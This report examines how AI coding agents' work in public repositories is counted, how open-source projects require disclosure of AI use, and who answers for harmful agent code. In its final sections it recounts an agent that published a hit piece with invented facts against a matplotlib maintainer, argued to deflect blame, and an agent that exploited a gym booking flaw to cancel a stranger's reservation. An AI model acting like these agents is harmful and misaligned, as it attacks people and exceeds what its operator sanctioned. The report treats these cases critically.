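Relying on one kind of mark can hide most of an agent's work. In the October 2025 snapshot of the World of Code archive, Khosravani and Mockus found only 3.3% of Claude Code's commits by searching the author field for its address. Counting only those commits would have ranked Claude Code fifth among agents instead of second. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* counts pull requests by bot account and lists 88,943 from Copilot in 30 days. It warns that this method misses work agents submit from people's own accounts.

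Khosravani and Mockus also compared their commit counts with the pull requests in AIDev.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Marked commits in World of Code |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot's cloud agent | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex opened 87% of these pull requests but made almost none of the marked commits, and the reverse is nearly true of Claude Code. The squash merges and incomplete search rules discussed earlier may explain much of this difference. Claude Code also usually commits directly, according to the study.

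The two methods also found mostly different projects. Up to July 2025, commit marks identified 7,102 repositories that used Claude Code, and a search of pull requests would have missed 79% of them. Of the 84,704 repositories in AIDev with Codex pull requests, commit marks identified only 37.

AIDev's ranking is now out of date. According to Amplifying, Codex opened about 82,000 public pull requests a week in September 2025, compared with 7,700 for Claude Code. In late November 2026, Codex opened 286,000 a week and Claude Code 1.9 million. Amplifying finds Claude Code's pull requests by their standard text, so a change in that text or in how often people delete it would affect the count. But Claude Code's count has grown about 250-fold, far too much for such changes to explain.

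### Missing repositories and unstable searches

Even a huge archive can miss most of the recent commits. Khosravani and Mockus found 886,122 Claude Code commits in one such archive from December 2025 to April 2026, or about 41,000 a week. Kinlan counted 2.6 million in a single week in March, more than 60 times that weekly average.

World of Code adds new repositories and recent commits with a delay. In one part of their analysis, Khosravani and Mockus report that 15% to 46% of later commits were missing. Even missing 46% would explain less than a twofold difference in commit counts. The archive had probably not yet found many of the new repositories where people use Claude Code. The researchers also removed copies of projects, which a GitHub search might count separately.

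These gaps make totals from different snapshots hard to compare. For example, Devin's monthly commit rate was roughly the same in the October 2025 and April 2026 snapshots, but its total was 54% lower in the second (98,493, compared with 215,998) because the first covers about a year and the second five months.

In the same census, agents' share of non-bot commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. These figures cover only the 315,426 projects with at least one agent commit during the period, and including other projects would lower the share. Some of the projects began using agents only in March, so part of the rise comes from new adopters rather than heavier use by existing ones.

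GitHub searches are more up to date but can be unstable. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* appears to give 11.5 million Claude Code commits for the week ending 25 October 2026. Amplifying reported 3 million for the following week, although Claude Code pull requests stayed at 1.6 million. Cursor's commit count also fell by more than two-thirds, while the counts for Devin and Jules, which have their own accounts, barely changed. These drops are more likely to come from an error in the text searches than from a sudden fall in use.

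Counting pull requests by account can also give wrong totals. Between late October and late November, the weekly count fell from 23,134 to nine for Jules and from 12,025 to 170 for Copilot's agent. Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real because it counts the agent's own account. But a 99% fall in four weeks could also mean that the agent had switched to a different account or that the search had stopped working.

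### Did Claude Code reach a fifth of commits?

With less than a month of 2026 left, SemiAnalysis's forecast of a fifth of public commits looks wrong for marked commits. Amplifying counted 3.8 million from Claude Code in the week of 23 November. That would be a fifth only if the weekly total had fallen to 19 million, a third of the number in March. Even the doubtful October figure of 11.5 million would be a fifth only if the total had not grown since March.

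The total has almost certainly grown. Willison (2026) quotes GitHub figures of 275 million commits a week in April and 7.38 billion a month in October, about a sixfold increase in the rate. Kinlan's figure of 57.8 million public commits for a week in March was about a fifth of GitHub's weekly figure for April. If public repositories still received a fifth of all commits in November, the share of public commits marked as Claude Code's would be only about 1%.

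A fall from 4.5% to 1% would mean that total commits had grown much faster than Claude Code's marked commits, not that people were using Claude Code less. Its marked commits rose from 2.6 million to 3.8 million a week over the same period. Willison attributes the overall growth to agents. If he is right, most of the agents' new commits must be in private repositories or have no mark that these searches detect.

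The forecast looks more accurate if applied to pull requests, which it wasn't about. Claude Code had marked 19.4% of the pull requests in Amplifying's sample at the end of October and 16.9% in late November. At the rates Amplifying reports, GitHub users open about 1,100 public pull requests a minute, so a sample of 1,990 covers only about two minutes, and the result could depend on which time zones and automated accounts were active then. Amplifying's count for a full day, 17.5%, supports the sample's result.

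### Correcting a detector's count

A detector could, in principle, include unmarked work. But the share of commits it flags isn't the agent share, because it misses some agents' commits and flags some human ones. With agent share *a*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, as before, the flagged share *q* is

*q* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Solving for the agent share gives

*a* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

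This correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Zarzycki used it to correct a language model's labels for the contents of instruction files.

Horikawa and colleagues' best detector has a recall of 0.497 and a false-positive rate of 6.27%, and it flagged 8.83% of commits. With these values, the formula gives an agent share of 5.9%. The table shows how this estimate changes with the false-positive rate.

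| False-positive rate | Estimated agent share |
|---|---|
| 4% | 10.6% |
| 5% | 8.6% |
| 6.27% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 2.0% |

When agents make few of the commits, most flags are false alarms, so a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change the estimate of the agents' share. Recall matters more when agents make most of the commits. If this detector flagged 40% of commits, the estimate would be 78% whether the false-positive rate was 5% or 6.27%, but it would fall to 63% if recall was really 0.6.

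The formula can't correct for wrong labels. The 5.9% above is just the share of marked commits in the test, because the detector's error rates come from the same labels. Suppose 5% of the commits labelled human were actually written by agents, about the proportion Ghaleb found among AIDev's human pull requests. If the detector flagged these as often as it flagged the marked ones, its true false-positive rate would be about 4% and the agent share 10.6%.

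Measuring false positives on commits from before agents existed would avoid this problem. But human commits have changed since then, so the older rate would probably be too low and make the agent share look too high.

### Comparing agents' work with people's

Researchers use the same marks to study what agents do, and their findings can reverse depending on whether they look at commits or pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus compared the two for Devin, which leaves marks on both. They used pull request titles and commit messages that begin with a standard type, such as `feat` for a feature or `fix` for a bug fix.

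| Devin's work | Features | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 45% | 27% |
| Commits | 21% | 46% |

Devin's pull requests mostly add features, while its commits mostly fix bugs. The researchers think the difference reflects how people deploy the agent. Part of it could also arise because a pull request that adds one feature may contain several commits that fix problems with it. The pull requests and commits also come from different repositories and periods.

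Comparisons between agents and people have the same problem. In AIDev, 43.0% of agents' pull requests add features, compared with 29.4% of people's, and a slightly smaller share of agents' are fixes. In World of Code, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits contain words associated with bug fixes, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. Agents appear to specialise in features in AIDev and in fixes in World of Code, possibly because Codex dominates AIDev and the World of Code figure is for Claude Code alone.

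Counting unmarked agent commits as human can also make people's work look more like that of agents. In the established projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, the median AI-assisted commit added three times as many lines as the median human one. In new projects the ratio was much smaller, at 42 lines to 29, mainly because commits classed as human were almost three times as large as in established projects.

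Robbes and colleagues find such a large increase in human output implausible and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits. Their explanation is reasonable, but new projects are also still adding basic features, which may take larger commits whoever writes them. If the researchers are right, studies that compare agents with people in new projects will understate the differences between the two.

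### What public data can support

Public counts provide good evidence that people use agents in a large and growing number of projects. Several groups, using different rules, measured the increase in commits, pull requests and instruction files. Provided that most marks are genuine, the counts also give a minimum for how much agents contribute, but not a maximum, because nobody knows what fraction of agent commits keep their marks. For example, marks on 5% of commits would mean that agents made 10% of all commits if half of agent commits are marked, or 20% if a quarter are.

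Two projects could use agents equally but have very different counts of agent marks, because some projects forbid agents from crediting themselves. Zarzycki found such a ban in 7.5% of repositories with instructions about commit messages.

Rankings of the companies that make agents are even less reliable, because they reflect where the tools leave marks much more than how much people use them. According to Amplifying, Copilot has 4.7 million paying users but only about 4 million attributed public commits, or less than one per user. Windsurf earns revenue from its editor but has no attributable output.

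Public data also give little evidence of how independently agents work. Amplifying examined 268 merged agent pull requests in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, and found that 44% had a review from a person other than the author. As with AIDev's review figures, someone may have checked the code without leaving a review.

Most activity on GitHub may be in private repositories, which outside researchers can't see. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests that began with an agent's draft in September. Amplifying's weekly figures for the six main agents in late October add up to only about 9 million marked public pull requests a month. Unmarked work could explain only part of the difference, because the same figures imply about 35 million public pull requests a month from people and agents combined. GitHub's count therefore almost certainly includes private repositories.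 Companies may use agents quite differently there, so the agent share measured in public projects isn't a reliable estimate of the share across the software industry.

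## What must contributors disclose, and can projects check it?

Contributors control most of the evidence of AI use, so projects usually have to ask them about it. Some open-source projects ban AI-written code and others require contributors to label it. A maintainer can see whether a commit has a label, but usually can't prove that an unlabelled commit needed one. The Linux kernel dropped its labelling rule in autumn 2026, partly for that reason.

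### Bans, labels and responsibility

QEMU, a program that emulates computers, banned the use of AI code generators in 2025. The patch that introduced the ban, *Define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*, covers contributions that maintainers know or suspect involved one. Hrdina proposed nearly the same text for libvirt, which manages virtual machines. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, had voted for a ban in April 2024.

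In May 2026 the QEMU developer Paolo Bonzini proposed relaxing the project's ban on AI-generated contributions. Bonzini (2026) argued that a blanket ban was easy to maintain while models rarely produced usable code, but had become harder to justify. The proposal would allow AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes, according to Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*.

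The Linux distribution Fedora combines mandatory and voluntary disclosure under the rules in *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025). Fedora's council approved the rules after several weeks of discussion (LWN, *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy*, 2025). LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, adopted its policy after low-value AI-assisted contributions increased during 2025 (LLVM, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*).

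| Project | Type of rule | What contributors must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo (2024), QEMU (2025) | Ban | Nothing, because the project refuses AI-generated content |
| QEMU (proposed in May 2026) | Limited use, with mandatory disclosure | AI help with the permitted kinds of change |
| Fedora | Mandatory for some uses, voluntary for others | Contributions whose "significant part" comes from a tool unchanged |
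| LLVM | Mandatory | Substantial amounts of tool-generated content |
| Linux kernel, until autumn 2026 | Mandatory, with a fixed label | Any "advanced coding tool", in an `Assisted-by` trailer |
| Linux kernel, since then | Responsibility, with disclosure in no fixed format | The origin of generated content |

These thresholds leave room for honest disagreement. If Ana takes a function from Claude Code and renames two variables, she might reasonably think that Fedora's rule for unchanged output doesn't apply, and a reviewer might disagree.

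Some developers would ask contributors only to take responsibility for their changes. *LLM disclosure* (Corbet, 2025) quotes a November 2025 exchange in which the kernel developer NeilBrown argued that people who understand a change and can defend it as if they had written it needn't credit the tool. Fedora and LLVM hold the contributor fully accountable as the author, but they also want the tool's use labeled.

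### What a sign-off certifies

The kernel and QEMU both rely on the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement about the right to submit code. By adding a `Signed-off-by` line with their name, contributors certify that one of three clauses applies:

- (a) They created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- (b) It builds on earlier work whose open-source licence allows them to submit it.
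- (c) Someone who had already certified it gave it to them, and they haven't changed it.

Contributors who sign off also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution. Someone who forwards another person's patch adds a second sign-off under clause (c), and each author of a joint patch normally signs off too (QEMU's *Code provenance*). The sign-off lines therefore form a chain of people who vouched for the code, whether or not they wrote it.

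The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add a Signed-off-by line, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The certificate is useful because the person who signs it can hold rights in the code and answer for a false statement, and an agent can do neither. The person submitting the code must review it, check its licensing and add their own sign-off.

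QEMU's ban rests on a stricter reading of the same certificate. The project considered it not credible to claim clause (b) or (c) for generated code, because there was no consensus on how the licences of training data affect a model's output. It also noted that the companies selling the tools have an interest in saying there is no problem. The kernel's rule makes Ana responsible for that risk, but signing gives her no information about what the model was trained on. In an earlier version of the proposal, Bonzini kept the legal concern but stressed that the DCO is about the right to contribute code, not "creative expression".

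Maintainers can only partly check compliance with the kernel's rule. A line reading `Signed-off-by: Claude` is an obvious breach. But Git has an option that adds the line with whatever name is in the settings, so an agent on Ana's machine could sign off as Ana Ruiz. The commit would look the same as if she had read the code and signed it herself.

### How the kernel's label failed

The kernel's labelling rule came out of a 2025 meeting of its maintainers. Kernel developer Sasha Levin promised to document what they had agreed, without committing to enforce it, and the result shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Contributors had to name the agent and the model's version in a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message. The kernel's patch-checking script initially reported this trailer as an error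 because it required an email address there. Levin (2026) submitted a fix in March.

In July the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the rule. He argued, in a message quoted by Pinchart (2026), that not everyone followed it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained why the information was being collected. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the same discussion that the label was already useful for many patches. In September the kernel project first tried a compromise, asking contributors only for `Assisted-by: LLM`.

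In October Levin proposed removing the requirement. About 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 had the label, although developers believed that AI use was much wider. Levin attributed the gap to many contributors not knowing about the rule and others ignoring it on purpose. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. By early November the rule was no longer on the kernel's published page.

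Nobody knows how many commits should have had the label, so the 10% is not a compliance rate. If AI had helped with half of the commits, about a fifth of those would have been labelled. The figure also understates how often people disclosed AI use, by an unknown amount. Corbet (2026), who looks after the kernel's documentation, wrote that at least one maintainer was removing the labels before accepting patches. The low disclosure rate that Raskin and colleagues found among "slop" pull requests isn't a general compliance rate either, because maintainers had complained about all of them.

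Linux kernel contributors are still expected to disclose AI use, even though the `Assisted-by` label was dropped. The *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which Levin's patch left unchanged, apply when a tool rather than a person in the sign-off chain wrote a meaningful amount of a contribution. Examples include a function written by a chatbot and a file that an assistant generated and a person then cleaned up. Contributors should disclose the tool's role in cover letters and changelogs. A search for `Assisted-by` would miss most of these disclosures, so a chart of the trailer would probably show a decline after October 2026 even if AI use in the kernel had grown.

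### What each reason for disclosure requires

People want disclosure for several reasons, and a label that serves one of them may be useless for another.

| Reason | Information needed | Is the contributor's name enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how to review a patch | Whether and how the contributor used AI, before the review | No |
| Responding to a copyright ruling against one model | The model, and which code it wrote | No |
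| Finding flaws typical of one model | The model and version, kept permanently | No |
| Research on AI use | Labels that contributors apply consistently | No |
| Getting questions answered or a bug fixed | Someone who understands the code | Yes |

Review was the main concern in the kernel. Burkov (2026) quotes an exchange in which Kroah-Hartman said he didn't care about statistics but wanted a signal for reviewing a patch. LLVM also wants labels to help reviewers, and its policy rules out using them to track which parts of the code are generated.

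For that purpose, how someone used the model matters more than which model it was. Boris Burkov listed seven levels of help, from having a model write a whole patch to learning something from an AI summary in a Google search. He labelled only patches that a model had written, with or without careful review. He thought that labelling patches for help with debugging or design would soon mean labelling almost all of them. The developer Lorenzo Stoakes agreed with that cut-off. David Hildenbrand suggested adding a few words on what the model was used for, such as `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases` (Pinchart).

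Disclosures do need to name the model if they are to help with licensing or security. Corbet recalled that the kernel project had asked for the name in case a court ruled against a particular model or a model turned out to tend to produce certain security flaws, but he wouldn't predict whether either use would ever matter. The change to `Assisted-by: LLM` removed the model's name, which ended both uses before the project dropped the trailer.

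Having to name the model can also discourage disclosure. Ted Ts'o, another kernel developer, pointed out that some people work with unreleased products whose names are secret (Chehab (2026)). A generic label would avoid this problem.

The copyright argument for labels is weaker than some critics of the kernel's decision suggest. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) cites US Copyright Office guidance that applicants should identify the human-written parts of a mixed work, and concludes that the kernel's licence, the GPL, would become unenforceable. The GPL requires companies that distribute the kernel to share their source code. But the quoted guidance still allows claims on the human-written parts, and the kernel contains decades of human work. A trailer also wouldn't separate the human-written lines from the generated ones.

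OpenInfra's *ai policy* warns that some vendors may keep the copyright in code their tools generate, which would prevent a project from accepting it. A contributor would have to read the tool's terms to find out whether this applies. Naming the tool in the commit could help others check, but the contributor would still need to check first-hand.

### Trailer, cover letter or documentation

The case for trailers is mainly practical. Stoakes preferred a standard label because people can see it immediately and search for it. PeskyPotato (2026), in *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, adds that Git already supports trailers, whereas a note in a merge request (another name for a pull request) would probably get lost. Squash merges can lose trailers too, but a trailer can at least stay with the code.

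Layton preferred the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of kernel patches, for disclosing AI use. It has room to explain how someone used AI without cluttering the permanent history. Kernel maintainers settled on this in October, according to an LWN article quoted by LPAR. Reviewers get the information when it is useful, but someone who later reads only the Git history won't see it.

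Others object to what a trailer implies about authorship. PHP Boy Scout's *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (2026) compares a commit to a signature on a contract and documentation to the credits of a film. The blog's writer doesn't mention AI in commit messages, so that a person answers for every change, and credits models in documentation and specifications instead. This neatly separates responsibility from credit, but it also hides the agent from anyone who studies the commits.

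Christian Tietze takes the opposite view in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*. He argues that if Claude Code made the changes and wrote the message, the commit should list it as the author, and a person can add a `Reviewed-by` line to show who is responsible. His recommended settings also make Claude Code the committer, so if Ana used them and forgot the `Reviewed-by` line, her name would not appear in the commit at all. `Assisted-by` avoids this because it records the tool while leaving the person as the author.

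### When honesty costs the contributor

Some readers want labels so they can avoid the labelled work. PeskyPotato asks developers to keep tagging their commits "so I can decide what to avoid", but accepts AI help with repetitive tasks when a person is clearly in charge. Layton asked whether maintainers would use the kernel's label to give a patch extra review or to ignore it. Laurent Pinchart replied that the label helped him decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it.

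Giving patches labelled as AI-written a lower priority can be reasonable. LLVM's policy says that reviewers' time is scarce and that contributors who submit a model's patch without reading it shift work to the reviewer. But the lower priority affects only people who disclose. If Ana labels a patch that she has checked line by line, it may wait longer than an unchecked patch from someone who used the same agent and said nothing. Careful contributors then have a reason to stop labelling, and the label becomes less useful to reviewers.

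Stoakes still saw some value in an incomplete label, because it lets maintainers start a conversation with contributors who admit using a model and cite a rule to those who don't. In October, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, rejected rules against particular tools and said that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever they use.

### How projects enforce the rules

Software can check a label's format but not whether an unlabelled patch should have had one. The kernel's script could check for a well-formed `Assisted-by` line, but it could not detect that an unlabelled patch came from a model. A question in a pull-request form might help contributors who don't know the rule, which was one of the kernel's problems, but people could still answer falsely.

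Projects can also address the agents directly. In *Add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, Levin proposed that the kernel's main introductory file point to the rules so that assistants would find and follow them. By September, the kernel's instructions for fixing bugs told assistants to add the `Assisted-by` trailer and leave out `Signed-off-by`. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who works on kernel tools, found it easy to teach an agent to record its role, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`.

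Such instructions work only if the agent reads and follows them. The PHP Boy Scout developer had a written instruction, in bold, not to add a trailer and still had to repeat it in new sessions. An agent could presumably also overlook an instruction to add one. A contributor can also override the project's instructions or make the commit by hand.

LLVM's policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, and this part is easier to check. A pull request from Devin's own account would at least lead maintainers to ask who had approved it. An agent working through Ana's account wouldn't stand out this way.

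Most enforcement therefore depends on maintainers' judgement. An LLVM maintainer who suspects a breach can post a standard reply asking the contributor to explain why the change is worth reviewing. If the contributor doesn't make the change smaller or more useful, the maintainer can ask moderators to lock the conversation. Fedora instead directs concerns to its council in private tickets. Kroah-Hartman asked kernel contributors whether they had used a model, and wrote "that's on them" about those who lied.

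Asking contributors to disclose AI use works only if they answer truthfully. Vlastimil Babka, another kernel developer, wrote in the July discussion that contributors can deny using a model and that there is "no definite proof" even when the signs look obvious. Babka thought this had probably happened in the kernel's memory-management code, but couldn't prove it.

### False accusations

Nobody can show from a finished patch that no model helped, as the open-tv dispute illustrates, so an honest contributor cannot disprove a suspicion of AI use. Under a rule like QEMU's, which covers suspected use, maintainers can reject a patch because of a mistaken suspicion. Newcomers are probably most at risk, because they have no earlier work for maintainers to compare the patch with.

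A detector score is weak support for such a decision, because most flags can be wrong where agents make few of the commits. In most projects, even a correct flag wouldn't prove that the contributor broke the disclosure rules. A Fedora contributor might have rewritten much of the model's output, in which case disclosure is only recommended. In an LLVM contribution, the generated part might not be substantial enough to require disclosure.

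Detectors also rely mostly on the commit message, where several projects tolerate AI help. Fedora doesn't require disclosure for correcting grammar or clarifying language, and LLVM lets contributors use tools to translate or edit descriptions they write themselves. Someone who writes code unaided and then has a model polish the English could follow both policies and still look like an agent to a detector. This risk is probably higher for people who don't write English comfortably.

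Maintainers may add to the confusion by using AI themselves. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that the kernel developer Jakub Kicinski announced funding in August to use Meta's models to review patches and to write and edit commit messages. A patch that a person wrote alone could then enter the history with a message written by a model.

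Maintainers who use LLVM's standard reply do less harm when their suspicion is wrong, because they ask about the value of the change and don't ask the contributor to admit using AI. An honest contributor can answer by explaining the change or making it smaller. LLVM also expects contributors to be able to answer questions during review. Their answers don't reliably show who wrote the code, since they could pass the questions to a model, but a maintainer can judge whether the answers are right and whether the code is worth having.

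Judging a contribution by its quality doesn't work when the rule depends only on the tool used. LLVM forbids using AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", which it reserves for people learning the code. A beginner's small, correct fix may look just like an agent's, so reviewers can't tell from its quality whether the beginner broke the rule.

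## Can harmful agent code be traced to someone responsible?

In February 2026 an agent submitted a fix for an easy issue that Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, had reserved for beginners. When a maintainer rejected the fix, the agent published an article attacking the maintainer by name. It was clear from the start which software the agent ran on, but the public still doesn't know who operated the agent.

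### The matplotlib case

On 10 February, the GitHub account crabby-rathbun (2026) opened a pull request that replaced some calls to one array function with a supposedly faster equivalent. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed it with a comment, which DeepakNess quotes, pointing out that the account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was for human contributors. OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs an agent on the user's own device.

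About 30 minutes later the agent replied with a link to its article of about 1,100 words, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. A further post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), listed the agent's next steps, including documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent later published an apology.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code and that maintainers spend time on beginners' issues to teach people. The project later decided the speed gain from the agent's code was too fragile to be worth having, so it would not have merged the code anyway.

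Several signs besides the website pointed to an agent. The account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji, which Willison (2026) recognised as typical of OpenClaw. Shambaugh collected the account's public activity and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The article appeared eight hours into that stretch. The agent also published long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them, and the posts contained invented facts. These signs make it very likely that a program wrote and published the article, but they can't show whether a person told it to.

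The operator then came forward anonymously and described the agent as a "social experiment" in fixing bugs in scientific software. Shambaugh published the statement. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a separate virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator's messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

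The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. In one line of the statement, the operator literally admits to telling the agent how to respond, but probably left out a "not". The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which described it as a "scientific programming God!" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of its lines had appeared.

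Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the article, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. These are personal estimates, and much of the evidence for the first possibility comes from the operator, who had a reason to play down their part.

The operator posted on the agent's blog, which is good evidence that they controlled it. It doesn't reveal their name or prove that the rest of the statement is true. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator deleted the virtual machine and its server. That probably destroyed the best record of what the operator had told the agent to do.

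### From a commit to a person

A commit trailer that credits Claude doesn't show which of the product's huge number of users gave the instruction. To trace the commit to that person, an investigator would need several other records, most of them private.

| What the investigator needs to find | Who holds the record | Who else can get it | In the matplotlib case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account that submitted the commit | GitHub | Anyone | `crabby-rathbun` |
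| The account's owner | GitHub, which may have an email address, login history and payment details | Police or a court that can compel GitHub | Not public |
| The agent's session | The operator, or the vendor if the agent runs in the cloud | Anyone the holder lets in, or a court | On the machine that the operator deleted |
| The model provider's customer | The provider, in its billing records and any logs it has kept | Police or a court that can compel the provider | Spread over several providers |
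| The person who gave the instruction | The operator or an employer | Often nobody, unless the session log survives | Someone anonymous |

A maintainer can ask for the private records but usually has no power to demand them. A lawsuit or police investigation might obtain them, but either would be slow, especially if the companies and the operator are in different countries. Even then, GitHub might have only a disposable email address.

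The search can also fail at the model provider. The commit may not show which provider an investigator should ask. If the operator ran an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider has a record. If a company shares one account among its developers, the provider may be able to name only the company.

Suppose Claude Code's fix to Ana's media player contained a flaw that let attackers read users' files. Ana would be easy to find because she uses her real name on GitHub. GitHub's record of who pushed the commit, if available, would confirm that the push came from her account. But if a colleague had started the agent on her computer, investigators would wrongly identify Ana as the person who ran it, and they could learn of the mistake only from the session log or the colleague.

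Identifying the person an agent worked for may not settle who is to blame. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, that had found a security flaw in an Australian gym's booking website, which didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested the flaw by cancelling the reservation of the first person on a waiting list, which moved its own user from fourth place to third. This agent submitted no code to a public project, but it harmed a stranger by exploiting a flaw. The gym could presumably identify the user from the waiting list, but it would also need a record of the agent's session to know whether the user had asked for the cancellation or only for a place in the class.

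### Who should answer for the code?

If a company built Ana's player into a product and attackers used the flaw against its customers, several people and companies could be partly responsible.

Ana submitted the code and could have read it first. Fedora and LLVM would hold her accountable as its author. But she gave the code away, and open-source licences usually disclaim liability for defects. She might also have read it carefully and still missed the flaw.

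The maintainer who merged the fix made it part of the project and was the last person who could have stopped it. Maintainers are also easy to find. But many are volunteers, and if they had to pay for flaws in strangers' code, they would have good reason to stop accepting it. In the matplotlib case, the maintainer rejected the code and became the target.

The case for holding the operator responsible is strongest when an agent submits code from its own account, because the operator chooses the task, supplies the credentials and can turn the agent off. The matplotlib agent disputed this in a comment that Shambaugh quotes. It argued that a boss who corrects an employee only after misconduct bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, and that an operator has few ways to discipline an agent.

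That argument has the comparison backwards, because a boss who gives no guidance until something goes wrong has usually been more careless than one who gives it earlier. This operator could have required approval before each post but didn't, and left the agent running for six days after the attack. Someone who didn't foresee an attack deserves less blame than someone who ordered it, but excusing operators because they weren't watching would reward inattention.

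The agent's vendor and the model's provider can change how the system behaves for everyone, and they are much easier to sue than an anonymous user. According to Shambaugh, ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked on their websites, which suggests that a provider's safeguards can help. But neither the vendor nor the provider chooses the projects an agent works on or writes its operator's instructions. In this case, an open-source program combined models from several companies with a personality file that the operator and perhaps the agent had edited, so no single company had designed the whole system.

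The company that sells the product profits from the player and can test it before release. It is also the only party most of its customers know. But it may rely on thousands of open-source packages, and it did not introduce the flaw.

More than one party can be responsible at once. It would be reasonable for the company to answer to its customers and the operator to answer to the project. The vendor is more responsible when the harm comes from the agent's default behaviour than when it comes from an operator's instructions.

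### Is it enough to hold the submitter responsible?

Some kernel developers would rather make the submitter answer for a change than record which tool was used. The strongest example in favour of this comes from coverage of the matplotlib case. The news site Ars Technica published an article about it containing invented quotations from Shambaugh, which a reporter had produced with AI. The site admitted this and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working. Readers could hold the publication and the reporter responsible without knowing which model had made up the quotations.

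The same reasoning applies to Ana if she submits code under her own name, whether or not she has read it. If she hasn't, the maintainer still knows from the rule whom to contact about the flaw. But the maintainer can't count on her to understand the code, and her understanding was one of the reasons for making her responsible.

Holding the submitter responsible works less well when an agent opens the pull request itself. The matplotlib pull request had no human submitter in the usual sense, since the operator told the agent to find and fix bugs and gave it very little supervision. A project could extend the rule to count the operator as the submitter. That would settle who is responsible in principle, but the project still wouldn't know the operator's name.

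If an account is anonymous, a project can usually do no more than refuse the code and block the account. This may protect the repository, at least until the operator opens another account, but it doesn't help someone whose reputation or data the agent has already harmed.

A responsible submitter also can't replace the other uses of attribution described earlier, such as finding flaws typical of one model.

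### Does the law require a label?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December. The duty doesn't cover source code, which the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists among the exceptions.

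William Fry's *Part 1*, a law firm's reading of the draft guidelines, explains that the Commission treats code as a technical output unlikely to mislead people. The firm thinks the exclusion probably covers comments inside the code, but not separate documentation or explanations. If so, a provider might have to mark a pull request description.

In practice, many such texts would still carry no mark. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting the duty, plain text needs a watermark only if it is longer than 200 tokens, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). The typical Claude Code commit message in the study by Horikawa and colleagues would be too short, at 73 words. The code of practice also lets companies restrict their plain-text detectors to verified experts, much as Anthropic already does.

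Another rule in Article 50, for AI systems that deal directly with people, comes much closer to identifying operators. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) applies this rule to coding agents that can interact with people, and says that agents must disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. An agent that argued with maintainers today as the matplotlib agent did would probably not comply. The matplotlib agent disclosed on its website that it was an AI, but the Commission doesn't accept a disclosure that appears only in a link or in documentation. The agent also never named its operator.

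However, the requirement to name the operator has a weak legal basis. The Act itself only requires that people know they are dealing with AI. The naming requirement comes from the guidelines, which aren't binding, so a provider could challenge it in court.

The duty also falls on the system's provider, who must design it to make these disclosures, not on everyone who uses it. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but not to components that aren't AI systems in their own right. Under the guidelines, a company is a provider if it builds a system and puts it into service under its own name. It is unclear whether that would apply to a hobbyist who connects OpenClaw to a model and names the result.

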